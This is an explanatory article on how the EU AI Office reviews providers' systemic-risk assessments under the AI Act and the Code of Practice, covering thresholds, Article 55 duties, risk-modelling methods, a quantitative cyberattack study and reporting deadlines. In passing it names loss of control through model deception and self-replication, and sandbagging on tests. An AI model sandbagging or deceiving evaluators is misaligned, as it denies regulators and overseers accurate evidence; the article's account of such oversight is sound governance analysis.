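# How the EU AI Office reviews AI providers' models of systemic risk

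## The AI Act's rules on models with systemic risk, and who enforces them

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it covers finished products, such as software that screens job applicants, but a separate chapter covers the large models that many such products run on. The strictest rules in that chapter apply to the few models capable enough to do harm across the whole Union. The companies behind those models must assess what harm they could do, reduce the risk, and account for their work to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies.

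### Models, providers and systemic risk

The Act distinguishes models from systems. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a model becomes a system once somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. A *general-purpose AI model* is one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. Large language models are the standard example. The definition, on the Commission's *Article 3* page, excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

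A *provider* is the company or other body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model. Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends the rules to providers outside the Union that place their models on the EU market, such as a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

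The AI Act defines *systemic risk* as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies and products that depend on the model. The Commission's announcement that enforcement had started, carried in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), gives the concrete cases: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights.

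The definition refers to the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances. On a literal reading, a model could drop out of the category just because newer models had overtaken it. In practice, the Act applies a cruder test, which stays the same until the Commission changes it.

### How a model comes under the stricter rules

*Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, placed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above this threshold. It puts the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at 10^23 operations, a hundredth as many.

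Computing power is only a rough measure of what a model can do, but it is known early. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* (a law firm's copy of one paragraph of the Act's preamble) notes that developers plan large training runs and set aside the computing power well in advance. A provider can therefore know that a model will cross the threshold before the model exists. In contrast, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release, according to the preceding paragraph of the preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*.

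A threshold based on computation has a weakness, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model from less computation. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets it at 10^25. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models above it. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for that decision. Those that Mishcon de Reya reproduces include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it has access to and the number of registered end-users. Under one criterion, the Act presumes a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. The European Commission expects that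 autonomy or tool use could be decisive for AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text.

The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. With the notification, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the category. The Commission may also designate a model that the provider should have notified it of but did not. It may also act on a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. A provider whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and only for reasons that have arisen since then.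 The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

### The four duties in Article 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The wording below follows *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act.

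- The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something harmful, and the provider must document it.
- It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
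- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate.
- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The Act's definition of a "serious" incident involving an AI system covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

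The second duty is the broadest, and Article 55 contains no method for carrying it out. It does not specify how likely a harm must be before a provider has to act on it, or how much mitigation is enough. CSET called the Act "relatively vague" on these points, which is fair. Articles 55 and 2 are also in some tension over models that have not yet reached the market. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, while Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before release. A provider could invoke the exemption if something goes wrong with a model it has so far used only in-house.

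### What a risk model is, and why a regulator would read one

A risk model is an account of the steps by which an AI model could lead to a given harm, with estimates of how likely each step is and how bad the outcome would be. In a cyberattack on hospitals, for example, someone has to want to carry out the attack, get access to the AI model, and get past the safeguards that make it refuse such requests. The model has to find a weakness that the attacker could not have found alone. The attack then has to get through the hospitals' defences and do damage before anyone fixes the weakness.

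Suppose, for illustration, that 200 groups a year try to use a model for such attacks, that one in ten gets past the safeguards, and that one in twenty of those succeeds because of the model's help. The expected number of successful attacks is 200 × 0.1 × 0.05, or one a year. If a new way of defeating the safeguards then circulates online and half of the groups get past them, the expected number rises to five, even though the model's score on a test of hacking skill stays the same.

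The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A test score measures what the model managed to do under test conditions, not either of those quantities. It is evidence for one or two of the steps that lead to harm, and may be poor evidence even for those, since testers can fail to draw out everything a model can do. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists this problem, known as under-elicitation, among the reasons providers should leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. CSET points out that providers also choose for themselves how much risk to accept. A regulator with only test scores could not tell whether a provider had chosen a sensible limit.

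Risk models are harder to check than test results. Another laboratory with access to the AI model can repeat a test, but a risk model also includes estimates that rest on judgement, such as how many groups would attempt an attack. A company with a launch date has reasons to bias these estimates. The regulator therefore needs test results for the links in the risk model that can be tested, and the risk model itself to see which links those are and what the provider has assumed about the rest.

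### The AI Office and the Commission

The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence. Article 3 defines it as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the AI Office in the Act as a reference to the Commission. When Article 55 requires a report to the AI Office, the legal recipient is therefore the Commission. The Commission also decides whether to designate a model, order a change or impose a fine. The Office's staff read the documents, test the models and prepare those decisions. The Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in the AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

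Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, although national authorities supervise many of the AI systems on their markets. This spares providers 27 different interpretations of the same duty. However, if the AI Office misses something in a provider's risk assessment, no national regulator can take up the matter instead.

Unlike an independent agency, the AI Office has no legal separation from the political and economic pressures on the European Commission. According to the Commission's *European AI Office* page, the Office enforces the rules on models and also promotes the use of AI in European industry, with units for innovation policy and robotics alongside the one for AI safety. Its decisions are issued in the name of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading providers are based. Soares reports that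 when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. None of this shows that the Office is lenient with any provider.

### The Code of Practice and who signed it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives much of the detail that Article 55 leaves out. Independent experts wrote it with input from companies, academics and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, Safety and Security, is for providers whose models carry systemic risk. It turns the four duties into concrete steps, such as writing risk scenarios and building risk models from them.

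Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But according to Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no "presumption of conformity". CSET wrote in 2025 that the Code does offer this presumption, meaning that regulators would assume a company which follows the Code also complies with the Act. Under Article 55, harmonised European standards give the presumption, to the extent that they cover the duties in question. A signatory can rely on the Code to argue that it complies, but the Commission can still decide that it doesn't.

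The Omnibus made few other changes to the rules on general-purpose models. It kept the definitions and classification rules but removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. It also extended the AI Office's exclusive supervision of AI systems built on these models to cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same group.

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small European firms, and the Commission describes the Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only that chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list,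 nor are DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) noted that Meta had announced its refusal before the first companies signed, and Soares found its position unchanged a year later.

The list has also changed. Euronews counted about 26 companies at the start, and at least one name, Accexible, was still on the European Commission's list in April 2026 but had been removed by September.

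A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties as one that does. Article 55 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta, which did not sign, would have to devise its own method for any model with systemic risk and persuade the Commission that it is adequate. CSET expects the Code to signal the depth and rigour required of non-signatories too, so it probably influences companies that did not sign.

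### When the rules apply

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and any model released from that date has had to comply. But the Commission could not use its powers to demand information or access to a model, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu described the year in between as time for providers to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not move the dates for general-purpose models.

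Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. All four models that CSET named as examples of systemic risk are in this group, so the Commission's new powers apply first to their successors.

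## How a provider models a systemic risk under the Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. Commitments 2 to 4 set out the risk assessment. A provider identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. Measure 1.2 requires a signatory to complete this cycle before it places a model on the market, and to repeat it later if, for example, an incident undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Between full assessments, the signatory runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a given amount of training computation. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

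### Identifying the risks

Measure 2.1 puts four risks on every signatory's list, whatever the model:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.* The model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for a malicious actor to design, acquire or release a weapon.
- *Loss of control.* People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and a model's building or improving other AI systems on its own.
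- *Cyber offence.* The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, for example by finding weaknesses in software automatically.
- *Harmful manipulation.* Someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The provider must also look for other risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, threats to privacy, the concentration of power and harm to animals' welfare. The provider then keeps the risks that meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

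The Commission's enforcement announcement named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four risks above. The Code, however, lists fundamental rights only among the five types of risk that a provider must check for systemic risks. After checking, a provider may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to fundamental rights, but it cannot rule out cyber offence or the other three risks in this way.

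When searching for systemic risks, a signatory must take into account incidents and near misses involving its model or similar ones, and any relevant information that the AI Office or the Scientific Panel has published or sent to it. The Office can therefore influence the assessment early. If it thinks providers are overlooking a risk, it can write to them. A signatory that ignores the letter has not followed Measure 2.1, but one that considers the point can still disagree.

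An appendix to the Code lists possible sources of risk. Some are capabilities, such as long-term planning, and others are propensities, meaning behavioural tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive. The list also covers affordances, meaning what a model's surroundings allow it to do, such as use certain tools. It also includes the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model, which no test of the model can measure.

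### Writing risk scenarios

Measure 2.2 is a single sentence that requires signatories to develop, for each risk, an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an "appropriate" level of detail. The glossary adds only that a scenario is one in which a systemic risk from the model might materialise. A provider could write one scenario for all of cyber offence if it could defend that as appropriate.

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have proposed a more systematic way to choose scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides a field of risk by actor, target and vector (the route of attack), then selects the most relevant combinations. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to cyberattacks. It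 ranks actors on a five-level scale from hobbyists to the most capable state hacking units. It discards unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, along with near-duplicates and cases where AI would add little. Nine scenarios remain, ranging from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a state against an arms manufacturer.

The selection also favours attacks that have been common in the past. This keeps the scenarios grounded, but it is a weakness in rules for the most advanced models, which may make new kinds of attack possible. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely novel threats would need a different approach. Under the Code's recitals, providers should extrapolate current trends in AI research and adoption when they identify risks, so a list of scenarios drawn only from past incidents would not be enough.

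The choice of scenario also affects the testing. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to use state-of-the-art techniques to draw out the model's abilities, whatever the scenario. As part of this, they must at least match what the misuse actors in the relevant scenario could get out of the model. This minimum is concrete and demanding if the scenario involves a professional criminal group, but it adds little to the state-of-the-art requirement if the provider's only cyber scenario involves amateurs.

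### Gathering the evidence

Commitment 3 has five elements: information that does not depend on the model, tests of the model, risk modelling, risk estimation, and monitoring after release. These elements may overlap, and the provider may have to repeat them.

Model-independent information (Measure 3.1) can come from incident databases, research literature, market analysis, forecasts, expert panels or interviews with members of the public. For a cyber scenario it would include how many criminal groups exist, how often they attack and what the attacks cost.

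Measure 3.2 covers model evaluations, which must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour they did not expect. The methods the Code lists include question sets, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a score), attempts to break the safeguards, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people carry out a task with and without the model. An uplift study is more useful for a risk model than a benchmark score because it measures how much the AI changes what people can do. However, Murray and colleagues note that such studies are expensive and sometimes impossible. Nobody can run a realistic trial in which a state's best hackers attack a defence company. Uplift studies can also test only systems that already exist.

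Appendix 3 sets standards for these tests. They must be internally valid and reproducible, and their results must be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Testers must guard against *sandbagging*, where a model performs below its ability during a test. Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed as safe, or the provider has searched early and found nobody qualified. A provider that finds nobody qualified must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

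Measure 3.5 requires the provider to keep collecting information after release, for example from user feedback, reports of broken usage rules or searches for known malware. The provider can use this information to correct the risk model's assumptions about how people would use the AI model, which are partly guesswork before release.

### What the Code requires of the risk model

The glossary defines systemic risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a systemic risk from a model might materialise. Measure 3.3 requires the provider to use risk modelling methods that are at least state of the art, to build on its scenarios, and to take into account the information gathered in the other steps.

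The Code defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is the way of working that providers of these models accept as best at a given time. A provider therefore cannot defend its method just by showing that its competitors use it. The recitals allow a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule the risk out.

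Yet the chapter does not name any risk modelling method that meets this standard. The provider chooses one and must be able to justify its choice to the AI Office on request. Without further guidance, a provider and the Office could read the same research and disagree about which methods are at its forefront. The independent experts who chaired the drafting recommended that the Office give ongoing guidance on how to comply as the field develops, and that the chapter be reviewed regularly, for example every two years. Their statement accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online version of the text.

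Measure 3.4 then requires the provider to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, again with methods that are at least state of the art. The provider can choose the format, such as a probability distribution, a table that combines a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, or a single word like "moderate" or "critical".

These provisions are in tension. If the forefront of research moves to numerical estimates, a provider that reports "moderate" can still point to Measure 3.4, which expressly permits it. The AI Office can reply that the freedom to choose a format does not extend to the method, and ask how the provider reached that result. I think the Office would have the better argument, because Measure 3.3 requires the same work even if the result is a single word.

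### Methods a provider can choose

The simplest risk model is a *causal pathway*, an ordered list of the steps between the AI model and the harm. It can be useful without numbers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of lateral movement, the stage when an attacker spreads from the first point of entry to the rest of a system. If attackers rarely get past that stage unaided, an AI model that helps with it matters more than one that helps with stages they already manage.

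An *event tree* starts with an event and branches forward into what could happen next. Suppose an employee opens a malicious attachment. The antivirus software may or may not catch it. If it doesn't, the security team may or may not notice the intruder. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

A *fault tree* starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. For a hospital to lose its patient records, an attacker must get in and the backups must fail. To get in, the attacker needs either a stolen password or a flaw in the software. Where either of two independent causes is enough, the combined probability is

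P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B).

If, in an invented case, the password route works 30% of the time and the software flaw 20%, the attacker's chance of getting in is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06, or 44%. If the backups fail half the time, independently of the route in, the hospital loses its records in 22% of attacks. The tree also shows that fixing the software flaw alone would only reduce this to 15%.

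No statistics exist for many of these probabilities, so risk modellers use *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting expert judgement. In SaferAI's version, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation for the risks of power plants.

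A *Monte Carlo simulation* combines such ranges by drawing one value at random from each, calculating the result, and repeating this many thousands of times. The output is a spread of possible losses.

A *Bayesian network* represents the risk model as a diagram of quantities connected by arrows, in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that point to it. In SaferAI's cyber models, the AI model's benchmark score is at the top of the diagram. The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated assuming that the previous step succeeded and that the AI model has that score. An attacker who is good enough to break in is also more likely to succeed at the next step, so multiplying the steps' average success rates would underestimate the probability that the attack succeeds. A network also makes updating easier, because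 a new benchmark score changes every estimate that depends on it.

Other researchers measure risk differently. According to Murray and colleagues' methodology paper, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) looked for the steps that take up at least 10% of an attack's resources and measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) place likelihood and severity in broad bands that span orders of magnitude, a compromise between numerical estimates and verbal descriptions. All of these approaches plausibly count as risk modelling under the Code's definition, since each specifies how a harm could occur.

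### A quantitative study of cyberattacks

SaferAI's cyber study shows what a full numerical model involves. For each of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimated four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They first estimated a baseline in which AI gives attackers negligible help. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by groups of about ten criminals, the baseline looks like this:

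| Factor | Best estimate | Low to high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Probability of success per attempt | 6.4% | Calculated from the steps of the attack |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the expected loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

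The first row illustrates how the researchers arrived at such figures. They assumed that there are about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware operators worldwide, and that roughly 200 of them are groups of the right size. They estimated that 40% of those groups attack companies of the relevant size, that 40% of these both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of these in turn break in through software flaws, which leaves about ten groups. Some of these shares come from industry surveys and others are assumptions. As a check, the researchers scaled up the ransom income implied by their model to cover all affiliates and got about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, put the actual global figure for 2024 at $813 million. The agreement supports the model's order of magnitude but is little evidence for any single factor.

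The study then estimated how AI changes each factor, using two benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For tasks of increasing difficulty, the experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI model able to solve them. This took so much expert time that the researchers did it for only one scenario, the ransomware attack above. For the other eight, they prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

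In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected losses above the baseline. The best results the study used for that date were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The estimates were significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve all the tasks. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attacks, while in others it mainly increased their success rate or the damage.

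In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The language model's output attributed this to current AI tools, which could slow attackers down or mislead them. However, its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average, so at least part of the fall is probably an artefact of the method.

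Comparing the human and simulated experts gives more reason for caution. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts did not agree closely with one another either, and one gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it.

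The study assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model, so its results describe the risk without safeguards. To use this method under the Code, a provider would have to add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past its safeguards, which the researchers suggest for future work. The study also leaves out any improvement in defences.

### Numbers or words

The main argument for numerical estimates is that people can check them and disagree about them precisely. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper gives the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If actual losses do not change, the model contains an error that reviewers can look for. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. Numbers also let people compare risks and set limits. US aviation rules, for instance, require that failures which would prevent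 a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Without some measure of risk, a provider cannot show how much a safeguard reduces it.

One objection to this kind of modelling is that a figure such as $102 million looks like a measurement but is largely a product of judgement. In the ransomware baseline, changing only the number of groups from its low to its high estimate raises the annual loss from about $10 million to $410 million. The link between test scores and real attacks has even less support, because no data connect the two and the study relies on what experts believe the connection to be. Neither benchmark fit ransom negotiations well, and the researchers chose Cybench because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well an attacker could encrypt files. Rare but catastrophic attacks may account for much of the expected harm, and experts find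 them especially hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

These are good reasons to distrust a single figure, but not to replace it with a word. "Moderate" could describe both $10 million and $410 million, and a reader couldn't tell which the provider meant. The estimate is equally uncertain either way, but a range with its sources shows the uncertainty. Comparisons are also likely to be more reliable than totals. If the estimate of the number of groups is wrong by the same factor with and without AI, the error cancels out when one result is divided by the other. The study recommends using its results for this kind of comparison.

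It is less clear how well this carries over to other risks. SaferAI intends its method for all four of the Code's named risks, but has tested it most extensively on cyberattacks, where there is data on the number of criminals and the losses they cause. Loss of control has no comparable record, so a numerical estimate would rest almost entirely on opinion. A provider might do better to describe the pathway carefully, test the steps it can, and give a broad range for the rest.

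### An invented cyber example

A small example with invented figures shows how the parts fit together. A provider is assessing a new model using a scenario in which criminal groups attack large companies. There are 200 such groups, and each year 10% of them make one attempt each. The model raises the share of attempts that succeed from 5% to 12%. Each success costs the victim €20 million.

| Quantity | Without the model | With the model | Where the figure comes from |
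|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 200 | Police and industry reports, plus judgement |
| Share that try in a year | 10% | 10% | Past incidents, plus judgement about motives |
| Attempts per year | 20 | 20 | Calculation |
| Attempts that succeed | 5% | 12% | Incident data without the model; test results and judgement with it |
| Expected successes per year | 1 | 2.4 | Calculation |
| Cost per success | €20 million | €20 million | Past losses, plus judgement |
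| Expected losses per year | €20 million | €48 million | Calculation |

The model adds 1.4 expected successes and €28 million in expected losses a year. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in a year rises from about 64% (1 − 0.95^20) to about 92% (1 − 0.88^20). The Code requires an estimate of both probability and severity. Expected loss alone would not distinguish a likely attack of this size from a rare one that costs a hundred times as much.

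Test results affect only one figure in this calculation, the 12%, and they do so indirectly. Suppose the provider runs an uplift study in which skilled testers complete 25% of a set of intrusion tasks without the model and 60% with it. Their success rate is 2.4 times as high with the model, so the provider multiplies the 5% success rate of real attempts by 2.4 to get 12%. The 25% and 60% are measurements, but applying their ratio to attacks on real companies is a judgement, because real defenders react and a real attacker may have only one chance.

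The other inputs do not depend on testing the model. One of them is the share of groups that attempt an attack, which stays at 10% in the table even though the model more than doubles their chances of success. A provider could have good reasons to assume this, for instance that the groups lack the staff for more attacks, but no benchmark would show whether the assumption is true.

### Deciding whether to proceed

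Under Measure 4.1, the provider sets its own criteria for whether €48 million a year is acceptable, describes them in its Framework and justifies them. For each of the four named risks, the criteria must include measurable risk tiers defined in terms of the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

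A provider may add risk estimates to its tiers but does not have to. In the cyber example, it could define a tier as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. A model that fails that test stays below the tier, even though the provider's own calculation shows that it more than doubles the expected losses. SaferAI's researchers criticize AI companies' safety frameworks for setting thresholds on what a model can do without ever measuring the risk. The Code permits such tiers, but the provider cannot ignore its risk model. The decision must take into account everything learned in the earlier steps, and the provider must justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. In the example, it would have to explain why staying below the tier is good evidence that the risk is acceptable when the expected losses have more than doubled.

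The decision must also include a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment, the possibility that someone gets around the safeguards, and errors in the assessment, taking into account how accurate similar assessments have been. The Code does not specify how large the margin must be. For example, a provider with a numerical estimate could require expected losses to stay at or below half its limit, and a provider that uses tiers could act before the model reaches the next tier.

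The provider must judge each risk separately and also decide whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, but the Code contains no method for adding the risks up. Losses from ransomware are measured in euros, while a biological attack would kill people and a loss of control may have no meaningful price. Even within cyber offence, Murray and colleagues found that nine scenarios were too few to show the change in total risk, because they had defined each one narrowly to keep it accurate.

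Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are not acceptable, or if it can foresee that they soon will not be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment from the first step before going ahead. It can also hold back or restrict the release, or withdraw a model already on the market. The signatory itself decides whether to proceed, and explains its decision to the AI Office in the Model Report.

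## What providers must send to the AI Office, and when

A signatory first tells the AI Office that a model is coming, then how it manages risk in general. It sends the Model Report, the most detailed document the Office receives from it, only when it releases the model. This report describes what the signatory found out about the model itself.

The table below lists the deadlines. The first comes from Article 52 of the AI Act and the others from the European Commission's Code of Practice. The last column applies them to an invented model. Its provider learns on 1 October 2026 that training will pass the Act's computing threshold, and releases the model on 1 March 2027.

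| Document | Deadline | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of the model | Two weeks after the provider meets the threshold or learns that it will | 15 October 2026 |
| Framework | Confirmed within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release, then sent within five business days | 19 November 2026 |
| Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the provider sends an interim report | 1 March or 22 March 2027 |
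| Model Report updates | Five business days after confirmation, and at least every six months for the provider's most capable models | 1 September 2027 |
| Framework updates | Five business days after confirmation, with a reassessment at least every 12 months | Reassessment by 1 March 2028 |
| First report of a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after the provider learns of its model's involvement | Only if one occurs |
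| Final report of a serious incident | 60 days after the incident is resolved | Only if one occurs |

A document is "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the provider's own rules require, so the provider controls when several of these periods begin. A provider that takes two months to approve an update has not missed the five-day deadline, although it may have broken a separate rule that updates should be completed within a reasonable time.

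### The Framework

The Framework covers all of a provider's models, so a company with models already on the market normally has one and only needs to keep it current. It describes the criteria for accepting risk, the safeguards the provider would need at each risk tier, and who in the company is responsible for what. The Code accepts, for example, an arrangement in which the executive who monitors the risks does not also run research or product development.

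For each risk with tiers, the provider must also estimate in the Framework when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have already reached, and explain its assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It gives the AI Office some warning of the next difficult case, possibly well before a Model Report exists.

A provider must reassess its Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or is not being followed. The reassessment must list every departure from the Framework since the last reassessment, with the reasons. This list would be valuable to a regulator, but the Office would have to ask for it, because the Code requires the provider to send only the Framework and its updates. Each update comes with a changelog that explains what changed and why.

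The Office also comments on what Frameworks should contain. It chairs a taskforce of signatories, which met for the fourth time on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a provider accept more risk than it otherwise would because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. The Office said providers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Providers could still dispute what counts as exceptional, since competitors release new models all the time.

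### What the Model Report contains

The report first describes the model's architecture, training method and data, capabilities, and differences from the provider's other models. It then describes how people use or will use the model, including any use in building or testing other models. The provider lists the versions it plans to release and how their safeguards differ. The provider also supplies the principles the model should follow, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt, which contains the instructions the model receives before a user writes anything.

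The provider must also justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margin, and explain how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. It must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. In the previous section's invented cyber example, the provider assumed that 10% of criminal groups attempt an attack each year. It could list a rise to 15% as one such condition, and if police data later showed that rise, it would have a clear reason to update the report.

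Much of the rest covers the risk assessment. The provider describes how it identified the risks, reports the results of its risk modelling, and justifies its estimates of probability and severity. It compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. It also explains its assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into other systems.

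These requirements concern the *results* of the risk modelling. A provider could report 2.4 expected attacks and €48 million in losses a year without attaching the calculation or the individual experts' estimates. But the same measure requires "any information relevant to understanding" the results. The AI Office can reasonably argue that this includes the inputs, because nobody can understand the 2.4 without knowing how many groups the provider counted and how often it expects them to succeed.

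The provider must include all model test results relevant to the risks, and explain how it ran and scored each test, how it drew out the model's abilities and, where possible, how people performed on the same tasks. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, plus any particular runs that matter for understanding a risk.

Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but they will often miss a fault in it. If a software bug spoils 10% of the runs, five random samples have a 41% chance of including at least one spoiled run (1 − 0.9^5). If the bug spoils 2% of the runs, the chance is about 10% with five samples and about 87% with 100. The Office can ask for a larger random sample, and would have good reason to do so for any test the provider's case depends on.

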